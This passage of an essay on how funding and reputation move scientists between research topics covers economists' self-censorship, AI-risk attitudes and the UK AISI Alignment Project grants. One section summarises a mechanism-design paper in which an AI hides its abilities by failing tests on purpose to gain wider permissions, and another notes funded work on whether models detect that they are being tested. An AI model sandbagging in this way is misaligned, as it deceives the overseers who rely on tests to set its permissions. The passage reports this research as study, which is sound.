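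It is also unclear how much of the fall is a change of topic. About half came from papers whose main question concerned gender, race or the environment, which suggests that economists did more than delete stray words. But a paper that kept its question and dropped every flagged word from its abstract would also disappear from this count. To look for such papers, Rohner and colleagues had the model identify each abstract's subject without the list. Exposed economists used fewer of the listed environmental words, but seem to have written about the environment about as often as other economists. The list covers only a quarter of papers on the environment, so an author can easily keep the subject and avoid the words. Avoiding them is harder in papers on gender or race, 85% of which the list covers.

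The most interesting result for a funder is that the fall happened in economics, a field that gets little federal money. Only 6.5% of the American papers acknowledged NSF money and 17.7% acknowledged any federal agency. More than half of the universities reported no federally funded economics research. The fall remained when the researchers left out every paper that acknowledged federal money, so economists were not simply protecting their own grants. Rohner and colleagues think self-censorship explains the result better, and add that economists may have been responding to what they thought administrators wanted.

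The share of a university's research money that came from the government predicted the fall, but the number of dollars did not. Seniority made no clear difference, and economists more than 12 years past their doctorates cut back about as much as their juniors, though one might expect tenure to make them bolder. Even if the foundation paid for all of Hallam's research, she might still feel pressure to avoid a sensitive subject if her dean feared for the medical school's grants.

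### Scientists with Chinese co-authors

A scientist can also lose standing because of her collaborators. From November 2018, the US Department of Justice's China Initiative put American researchers with ties to China under suspicion. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science*, followed 6,926 US-based scientists who had written at least three papers with Chinese co-authors between 2009 and 2013. The comparison group was 13,685 similar scientists whose foreign co-authors all came from other countries.

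From 2019, the first group received 17.5% less federal funding a year than the second. At that rate, a scientist who usually raised \$200,000 a year would lose \$35,000 a year, or \$175,000 over five years, and another funder would have to replace that money for her to break even. Reviewers' doubts may not explain all of the loss, because surveys suggest that some of these scientists stopped applying. By the end of 2021, 92% of the first group were still publishing, compared with 95% of the second.

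Those who stayed changed topics more than the comparison group. To measure this, Li and colleagues looked at the journals that each paper cited. If $V$ is the mix of journals in a new paper and $B$ is the mix in the scientist's papers from the previous period, the size of the change is

$$1 - \cos(V, B)$$

which is 0 for an identical mix and 1 for no journals in common. A physicist who used to cite journals A and B equally, and now cites B and C equally, scores 0.5. References are harder to relabel than an abstract, but this measure has a different weakness. A scientist who stops working with a Chinese partner also loses the references that the partner used to supply, and may seem to have moved further than she has.

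Li and colleagues conclude that winning back lost funding was not the only reason scientists changed topic, because the shift was already visible in papers that appeared before each scientist's first new grant. Some seem to have switched because they expected trouble.

Changing topic appeared to help. Among scientists who changed topic, those with Chinese co-authors received about as much federal money as their matches, while among those who stayed on their old topics, they received less. This could be a selection effect, because scientists with the best ideas for new work may have found it easier both to change topic and to raise money. Changing topic can't remove suspicion based on a scientist's name or past papers, and it gave no detectable protection to junior scientists or those of Asian descent. In sensitive fields such as nanotechnology, it was associated with even larger losses.

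### Health grants attacked in Congress

The best evidence on what scientists do after a public attack is older. In July 2003 Patrick Toomey, a Republican congressman, proposed cancelling five NIH grants, four of them for research on sexual behaviour. The House rejected the proposal by two votes. That October a congressional aide accidentally sent the NIH a list of more than 250 grants held by 157 researchers. The NIH reviewed and defended them all, and no one lost a grant.

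Kempner (2008), in *The Chilling Effect*, interviewed 30 of the researchers and later surveyed all of them, receiving 82 replies from 162 people.

| What researchers reported | Share of the 82 |
|---|---|
| Removed "red flag" words from later proposals | 51% |
| Reframed studies to make them less sensitive | 7% |
| Dropped a study or chose not to renew it | 17% |
| Became more likely to look for money outside the NIH | 25% |
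| Changed job or country because of the controversy | 5% (four people) |

One researcher continued disputed work under a safer name to hide it from a funder's critics: "I do not study sex workers, I study 'women at risk'". NIH staff often recommended such changes. Relabelling makes the work harder for other scientists to find, and newcomers may not learn that the subject exists.

Some respondents changed their research topics as well as their wording. One stopped studying single people with minority sexual preferences and turned to the sexual health of married heterosexual couples. However, 10% felt pride at being on the list, and another 37% felt pride mixed with anxiety and anger. Even those who said the attack had strengthened their commitment censored their proposals.

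Kempner had no comparison group, and half of the people on the list did not reply. Still, the answers show how much a threat can affect research even when the government doesn't carry it out. About 14 people, or 17%, dropped studies they had wanted to do. A private funder could probably have recruited them for much less than it would cost to interest an outsider. But the researchers said that only federal grants could pay for the large studies they wanted to run. All but eight of the 82 had already sent the NIH another proposal.

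### AI extinction risk before and after 2023

No comparable study seems to exist for AI extinction risk, the possibility of advanced AI wiping out humanity. The subject was marginal in universities before 2023, and well-known researchers sometimes mocked it. In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese technology company Baidu, compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

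Yet many AI researchers did take the possibility seriously. In a 2016 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, 352 researchers who had published at leading machine learning conferences gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance that human-level AI would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Few of them worked on preventing it. Fear for their reputations could explain this, but so could a lack of grants or well-defined problems, or a belief that the danger was decades away.

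Yoshua Bengio's recollections support the last of these more than the first. Bengio (2026), in *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’*, admits that for a long time he played down colleagues' arguments that they were building something unsafe. He says he believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved, and told himself that any catastrophe was remote. He does not say that he feared what other academics would think.

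In March 2023 thousands of people, including Bengio, signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of the most powerful AI systems for six months. In May a shorter statement called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton, who had shared the 2018 Turing Award with him, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. After that, it was hard to claim that no serious computer scientist cared about the subject.

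The letters seem to have changed what researchers would say in public more than what they believed. When Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers later in 2023, the median chance of an extremely bad outcome was again 5%. In a 2025 survey of 111 AI experts by Severin Field, 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence. This is one of the field's basic ideas, that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as avoiding being switched off. The survey suggests that outsiders now need an introduction to the subject more than they need their peers' approval to study it.

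In 2026, Ben Green, an Oxford mathematician, announced on Terence Tao's blog that 42 mathematicians who are Fellows of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, had written to its president about existential risk from AI. In *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, Green (2026) responds to the suspicion that such warnings are company hype by saying that mathematicians can see the speed of progress for themselves. In October, Hinton and Bengio joined 400 scientists in calling for an international regulator, Nichols (2026) reports in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*.

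None of this evidence measures whether working on AI extinction risk harms a scientist's career. The Fellows of the Royal Society who signed the letters have secure reputations, and signing takes a minute, so we can't tell from the letters what would happen to a postdoc who spent three years on the subject. The surveys covered what researchers believed about AI, but not whether they would hire, cite or fund a colleague who worked on extinction. Claims that the topic damages careers, or that it no longer does, therefore rest on anecdotes.

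A fairly cheap experiment could test whether a topic harms a scientist's standing. Researchers could pay several hundred professors to rate a job candidate's research plan, and randomly vary one paragraph. Half the plans would present the candidate's theorems as a way to keep AI systems reliable, and the other half would present the same theorems as a way to prevent human extinction. Since the candidate would otherwise be identical, a difference in the ratings would show how much the topic affects the candidate's standing.

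### The newer cost of working with AI companies

Working with AI companies became less respectable, at least among mathematicians, even as concern about AI became more so. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics. Three days later 25 Fields medallists published a protest against the companies' race to solve such problems. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao 2026) reproduces the text. The medallists argue that solving a problem is only a means to understanding, and that companies rush to announce solutions without a proper write-up or credit to earlier work.

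The medallists use "misalignment" to describe a conflict between the companies' goals and those of mathematicians, although they see it as part of wider alignment problems in society. They don't ask anyone to refuse company money and don't mention research on AI safety. By 18 September the declaration had more than 7,000 signatures, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026).

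A mathematician who accepts a company's offer now has to consider how those 7,000 people will see it. Tao had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI a few months before. *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* (Howlett) reports that he later referred to it with mixed feelings as "that infamous advertisement" and wrote that the situation had become much worse. This is only one person's regret, and his standing has hardly suffered. The Royal Society letter is a more concrete example. Tao, a Fellow, supported the letter but could not sign it because he had worked with the AI industry, and its organisers wanted signatories whom nobody could accuse of protecting a company's interests.

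Mathematicians disagree about the medallists' objections. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied that the objections "will not age well", because standards of proof and understanding have always changed. Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, published his reasons for not signing. How much standing a scientist loses by joining a company therefore depends on which colleagues' opinions she cares about.

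Safety researchers face more direct pressure. In an October 2026 letter, Bengio called on employees who put safety first to leave the frontier companies, which build the most capable AI systems. He addressed it to researchers he had trained and to those who had learned from his work, and his approval probably matters to them. A month earlier, in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) explained his move to METR, an independent organisation that evaluates how safe AI systems are. He argues that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety.

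Bengio has an interest in researchers leaving their companies, because he founded LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build trustworthy AI and might hire some of them. LawZero has received CAN\$300 million from the governments of Canada and Germany, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). But that money also makes his advice easier to follow, since safety researchers who leave a company need somewhere else to work.

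Suppose a number theorist could do the same safety research at a company, which offers her \$300,000 a year more than her university, or at a non-profit, which offers \$100,000 more. If she puts the loss of her colleagues' respect at \$250,000 a year for the company and \$20,000 for the non-profit, she would be \$50,000 better off at the company than at her university and \$80,000 better off at the non-profit, so she would choose the non-profit. She would choose the company if she put the loss from joining it at less than \$220,000, and the company's advantage would be greatest with people who don't care what mathematicians think. So independent funders have the best chance with scientists who care a great deal about their standing among academics, which probably includes many of the eminent ones.

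### Whether safety research now brings prestige

Some recent events suggest that AI safety research can improve a scientist's standing. Jacob Tsimerman won a Fields Medal in 2026 and soon announced that he was leaving the University of Toronto for OpenAI. He called AI safety the most important issue of our time, according to BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize*. A doctoral student who sees a mathematician with his choice of posts pick this one might reasonably conclude that the subject has become a good one for building a reputation. Its famous supporters, government money and press attention support the same conclusion.

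Tsimerman's move is weak evidence for that conclusion, because he had the medal before he joined. His prestige helps the subject, but it is not yet clear how the subject will affect his standing. Like many medallists before him, he was secure enough to try an unfamiliar field. The podcast TOE, which interviewed him ten days after the award, describes the move as temporary and as one he is making while grieving. He also disagrees with parts of the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), an earlier call for action on the use of AI in mathematical research that the International Mathematical Union has endorsed. He may therefore care less than most mathematicians about the objections to working with AI companies.

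For a younger scientist, the effect on her standing would depend on who is judging her. An AI company may value two years on a safety team more than any paper in number theory, while a mathematics department may prefer the paper. If she wants to stay in AI, safety research could help her career even if every mathematician she knows disapproves. If she hopes to return to a mathematics department, she would depend on colleagues who have only begun to decide what they think of such work. A funder could reduce that risk by paying for the work inside mathematics departments, where she would keep her post and her colleagues could judge her theorems.

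## Grants that drew established academics into AI alignment

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) funds safety research in scientists' existing departments. In July 2025 it opened the Alignment Project, a targeted call designed so that researchers could apply using their existing methods. Sixty projects won grants, some led by eminent academics. The awards are too recent to show a lasting change of subject, but comparing each funded project with its leader's earlier papers shows how much that person had to change their research.

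### The offer and the selection

UK AISI offered £50,000 to £1 million per project, plus computing worth up to £5 million, according to Boston University's *Andrea Lincoln appointed to expert advisory board* (2025). Shortlisted teams also got a research sponsor, an expert who helped them refine their proposal. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* describes the institute's researchers as people winners can "bounce ideas off" during the work.

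The Alignment Project's money comes from governments, charities and AI companies. The fund began with over £15 million and had reached £27 million by the first awards, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business also contribute. A mathematician who would refuse a grant directly from a company may accept one from this fund, because a government body runs it. The fund is not fully independent of the companies, however, since UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allows each funder to score applications by its own criteria.

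UK AISI organised its research agenda by discipline, and in *Our priority research areas* it advised readers to skip to their own. In *Economic Theory and Game Theory* it invites economists to find incentives that steer AI agents towards good outcomes, and in *Learning Theory* it asks how the course of training shapes what a model does in new situations.

More than 800 applications arrived from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, so an applicant had about a 7.5% chance at the start and a 59% chance once shortlisted. The two stages matter to busy professors because most applicants never have to write a full proposal. Suppose a professor values a grant at £100,000, a short outline takes £3,000 worth of her time, and a full proposal takes another £25,000 worth. Writing both at once would take £28,000 worth of time for an expected gain of £7,500. With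 two stages, she has a one-in-eight chance of having to write the full proposal, so she expects to spend about £6,200 worth of time, and applying is worthwhile.

UK AISI judged outlines for the Alignment Project on relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use and the strength of the team, but not on whether the research would happen anyway. For its smaller Challenge Fund, it wanted research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding", according to UK AISI's *Grants*. The Alignment Project welcomed people just beginning to explore the subject, but it also asked each team for its five most relevant past outputs, and a newcomer would have had little to list.

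The institute normally pays winners monthly, after they report on milestones. Such close supervision might make a scientist feel controlled.

In February 2026 the UK government promised a second round for that summer in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The round did not open, so any professor who had spent the spring reading about alignment in order to apply could not do so. By August the project's website described a similar programme as unlikely in 2026, although the institute still expects to run other academic grants. The site gives no reason. Irving and two colleagues from the team that ran the project had left to found Resolution, which may have contributed.

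### Two economists and an AI that hides its abilities

Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are leading theorists of mechanism design, the branch of economics concerned with rules that lead people with private information to act as the rule-maker wants. Mechanism design includes auction design, so their case is the closest real counterpart to the move Hallam's foundation has in mind.

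*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) treats an AI as an agent whose aims and abilities are both unknown. The AI can hide an ability by failing a test on purpose (sandbagging), but it can't fake an ability it lacks. Suppose a company tests its AIs and then decides how much each may do unsupervised. If the more capable AIs are also better aligned, the company can give wide permissions to any AI that passes a hard test, because a trustworthy AI gains by passing and an untrustworthy one can't pass.

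If more capable AIs are worse aligned, the company would like to restrict the ones that pass the test. A capable AI would then fail on purpose to get the wider permissions meant for weaker ones, so the test reveals nothing useful, and the company does best to give every AI the same permissions.

Bergemann and Morris have used this method for decades. They cite their own work from 2005 on rules that don't depend on knowing exactly what people believe, and from 2019 on designing what information people receive. The idea that only some claims can be checked goes back to a 1986 paper by two other economists. A sceptic might therefore suspect that Bergemann and Morris have relabelled existing research by replacing "employee" with "AI".

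Part of the paper is evidence against that suspicion. In one result, a designer gets several AIs to reveal themselves by scoring each on what it reports about the others. This requires rewards that can be arbitrarily large at no cost, which is possible when training an AI but not when paying staff. Bergemann and colleagues also thank Jacob Pfau, who was on the institute's alignment team, and Cecilia Wood, who posted the call's economics agenda online in UK AISI's *Research Areas in Economic Theory and Game Theory* (2025). The conversations that came with the offer seem to have influenced the research.

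Bergemann and Morris applied their existing tools to a new problem, and had a long preliminary paper about six months after the institute announced the awards. Bergemann had already written about language models in early 2025, before the call, in work with Alessandro Bonatti and Alex Smolin on how companies should price access to them. Smolin and the economist Piotr Dworczak won a separate Alignment Project grant, according to TSE's *Congratulations to Alex Smolin!* (2026).

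They are also continuing their older research. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) cites both the alignment paper and another 2026 paper, by Bergemann, Morris and Tibor Heumann, on how information design and mechanism design fit together. Judging whether alignment has become a large part of their work will require counting all their publications over several years.

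### A physicist's method for training neural networks

Eva Silverstein of Stanford is a theoretical physicist known for work on string theory and the early universe. She and Surya Ganguli, also at Stanford, won a grant to make the training of AI systems more predictable.

Training a neural network means adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until its error on the training data is low. The usual methods work like a ball rolling downhill with friction, and it is hard to predict which low point the ball will stop in. Silverstein's method, Energy Conserving Descent, removes the friction. It works more like a snowball that grows heavier as the error falls, and so slows down in good places without stopping. Because the total energy stays constant, physics gives a formula for how likely training is to end at any particular setting $\Theta$ of the parameters:

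$$p(\Theta) \propto \frac{1}{(F(\Theta) - F_0)^{k}}$$

Here $F(\Theta)$ is the error, $F_0$ is the lowest error expected, and $k$ depends partly on how the researcher sets up the method. If $k$ is 10, a setting with half as much excess error is $2^{10}$, or 1,024, times as likely.

This predictability is relevant to alignment because researchers hope to use it to steer training towards well-behaved models. The formula alone does not do this, because it depends only on the error. A model that shares its developers' aims and one that merely behaves well during training could have the same low error, and any one setting of either kind would then be equally likely. Which kind training produces would depend on how many settings produce each. The institute says the project will examine whether predictability brings control.

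Silverstein had started working on this subject alongside her physics years before the call. She and G. Bruno De Luca published the method in *Born-Infeld (BI) for AI* (2022), prompted partly by other physicists' work connecting optimisation with theories of the early universe. The NSF and the Simons Foundation's programmes for leading theorists and for cosmology helped fund the work, so money given for physics supported a paper on machine learning. De Luca, Gatti and Silverstein improved the method in *Improving Energy Conserving Descent for Machine Learning* (2023).

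Even the specific change that the grant will test had already appeared in a preprint dated 2 February 2026, less than three weeks before the institute announced its awards. Silverstein, Kunin and Shyam (2026) explained in *Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training* why the method had performed badly on transformers, the design behind modern language models. Some of a transformer's parameters can rotate together without affecting its output, and the method wasted energy on that motion. Adding fixed random numbers to part of the network solved the problem.

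The application process could have encouraged that paper, since proposals were due the previous autumn, but it can't explain the method. The grant's main contribution is probably computing power for larger tests, since Silverstein and colleagues tested their change on a model with 124 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Ganguli was not new to alignment funding either, as his name is on a list of interpretability grants in Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022).

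### A founder who had already changed course

Yoshua Bengio's non-profit, LawZero, won its grant for what it calls Scientist AI, a system meant to explain the world without pursuing goals in it. One part tracks where web data came from and how reliable it is, so that the system can separate fact from opinion. In another part, one component proposes hypotheses and a second checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning, and LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible.

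Bengio is the most famous recipient and the one whose research agenda the grant changed least. A 2025 paper he co-wrote on Scientist AI, cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), appeared five months before the call opened. LawZero also has CAN\$300 million from Canada and Germany, and even the largest Alignment Project grant would be less than 1% of that. The grant may pay for experiments that LawZero would otherwise have done later, but it can't have persuaded Bengio to take up the subject.

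Bengio also sits on the project's expert advisory board, according to the UK AI Security Institute. The panel that assessed full applications was independent of the sponsors who had helped write them, which addresses one conflict of interest, but the institute does not seem to have explained publicly how it handled Bengio's conflict. ARC faced a similar case in its alignment contest, where it ruled its board member ineligible and said so.

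### What people keep when they keep their tools

| Recipient | Tools kept | Nearest work before the grant | How far the project moved them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bergemann and Morris | Mechanism and information design | Rules for people with private information | To a new problem, by a familiar method |
| Silverstein | The physics of moving bodies | The same training method, from 2022 | A short way, towards larger tests and questions about alignment |
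| Bengio's LawZero | Machine learning | The same system, from early 2025 | Hardly at all |

The institute picked these three projects to show the range of its portfolio, so they needn't be typical of the 60. They do suggest that an offer can quickly draw eminent scientists to a problem if it lets them keep their tools, because this removes most of the work of switching fields. Bergemann and Morris had no laboratory to replace and didn't need to retrain. Their reputations are also safer than if they had started publishing experiments on language models, because economists can check and respect their theorems whatever they think of AI risk.

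Researchers who can move into a new topic easily can also leave it easily. If Hallam spent two years learning epidemiology, she would have a reason to keep using it after the foundation's money ended. If the foundation instead asked her how hospitals should share isolation rooms, she could answer with auction theory and be working on frequency auctions again within a month. A funder who designs problems around researchers' existing skills should expect faster work, but probably also more researchers to leave.

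Researchers' tools also influence which version of a problem they solve. Mechanism design starts from an agent with preferences. Bergemann and colleagues accept that nobody knows what preferences an AI has, if any, but argue that an AI whose choices are consistent can be treated as if it had some, and that commercial pressure will make AIs more consistent. If they are wrong, their theorems will apply less well to real systems, and an economist would be slower to notice than someone who trains models every day. This risk is part of why a sponsor who knows the systems is useful. Bergemann and colleagues call their examples oversimplified and hope that experiments will follow.

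The grants may redirect the staff they pay for more than the professors who win them. The ELLIS Institute in Tübingen won two years of funding for three principal investigators, and the grant pays five researchers to study full time whether AI models can detect that they are being tested (ELLIS Institute, 2026). Four Canadian projects, which drew on fields such as game theory, statistics and physics, received \$165,000 each for one year with a possible second, according to CIFAR's *Four new Canadian research projects join the UK-led international AI Alignment Project*. That would pay for one or two postdocs, who will choose their next jobs partly based on what they learned in this one.

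### Earlier and larger offers

OpenAI had tried something similar in December 2023 with its *Superalignment Fast Grants*. It offered academic laboratories, non-profits and individuals \$100,000 to \$2 million each, from a \$10 million fund set up with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. OpenAI sought people "excited to work on alignment for the first time" and promised answers within four weeks of the closing date. It also offered doctoral students \$150,000 for a year.

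OpenAI disbanded the team behind the programme in May 2024, five months after announcing the grants, when the team's two leaders left. It does not seem to have published any assessment of how many winners were new to alignment or whether they stayed in the field. A professor who had counted on a second grant would have had to find another funder.

The 2022 grants that included Ganguli's have had longer to show results. Open Philanthropy, the charitable funder that recommended them, put the total at \$15.7 million, while Good Ventures reports \$16.6 million. Two of the professors who received them, Samuel Bowman of New York University and Roger Grosse of the University of Toronto, went on to do alignment research at Anthropic. Their interest lasted, but both already worked on machine learning and AI companies were competing to hire people like them, so a salary might have drawn them to alignment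 research without the grants.

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has directed more than \$4 billion in grants since 2014, according to Ohio State's *Event Recap*. In February 2025 it invited proposals for about \$40 million of technical safety research in 21 areas, initially asking for only 300 words. Outsiders could therefore find out with little effort whether an idea was suitable, but a rejected applicant might have spent only an afternoon on the subject, too little to change anybody's interests. No study of the winners' later work seems to exist.

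Crediting any one funder will be difficult, because the same people apply to several. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), for example, acknowledges grants from both the Alignment Project and Coefficient Giving.

Scott Aaronson's offer was a temporary job, the two-year leave at OpenAI that he began in 2022. His best-known project there was a hidden watermark that would let someone with a secret key recognise text written by an AI. At each step, a language model gives every possible next word $i$ a probability $p_i$. Aaronson's scheme uses the key to calculate a random-looking number $r_i$ between 0 and 1 for each word, and picks the word with the largest value of

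$$r_i^{1/p_i}$$

Suppose the model gives "cold" a probability of 0.8 and "icy" 0.2. If the key produces 0.5 for "cold" and 0.6 for "icy", the scores are 0.42 and 0.08, and the model writes "cold". If it produces 0.3 and 0.9, the scores are 0.22 and 0.59, and the model writes "icy". Over many sentences, each word appears about as often as its probability predicts, so readers notice nothing. Someone with the key can see that the numbers for the chosen words are suspiciously high.

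Aaronson's watermark relied on random-looking numbers that depend on a secret, a standard tool in cryptography and complexity theory, so he also kept his tools. The watermark would do more to catch misuse, such as a student handing in an AI's essay, than to make an AI pursue its developers' aims. OpenAI had built a prototype but not released it when he left. He has since kept working on alignment in Texas, still as a sideline.

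In July 2026, Coefficient Giving committed \$160 million to Resolution, more than four times the size of the whole Alignment Project. Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands \$160M Commitment* (2026) reports that Resolution was founded only the month before. Of the grant, \$108 million is certain and the rest depends on hiring and computing needs. In *Announcing our \$160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, Resolution's founders promise pay "well above nonprofit and academic norms", though without matching the shares that AI companies give their staff.

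Resolution wants 40 to 80 people within two years, most of them experienced. A professor who joins full time would give up far more than a winner of an Alignment Project grant, and would have less to return to. One founder, Daniel Murfet, gave up a tenured post in pure mathematics to apply geometry to how neural networks learn. He did so before Resolution existed, so its salaries can't explain his choice. Whether those salaries attract mathematicians less committed than he was will be one of the more informative results of the next few years.

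### What the rejected applicants could show

The funded projects alone don't show what Bergemann and Morris would have done if the institute had turned them down. They might have written the same paper a year later, or returned to questions about human bidders. In Sweden, rejected applicants shifted about as far towards the funder's topic as winners did, so counting the winners' alignment papers would probably exaggerate the effect of the money.

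The institute could make three comparisons with the records it holds.

| Comparison | What it would mainly measure | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| 60 winners with 41 shortlisted losers | The grant | Reviewers chose the stronger proposals |
| 41 shortlisted losers with about 700 teams rejected earlier | Four weeks of work with a sponsor | The shortlisted teams may have been keener from the start |
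| All applicants with similar scientists who did not apply | The call and the effort of applying | People already interested were likelier to apply |

With only 60 winners and 41 losers, a comparison would reliably detect only an effect of about 0.28 or more, if topic shifts vary as much as the Swedish calculation assumed. That is over twice the whole shift among the Swedish applicants, so a result of zero would be weak evidence that the grants had no effect. The comparison would still detect a large effect, which is what a funder wants if it hopes to move eminent people a long way.

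The data would be easy to assemble. Every applicant named up to five relevant past outputs and gave a link to a publication record or career profile. The institute could use these to score how much each proposal differed from its author's earlier work, then track what each person published. It could also ask rejected teams whether another funder had paid for the project, which publication records often miss. A first comparison would be worth making in 2029, three years after the awards.
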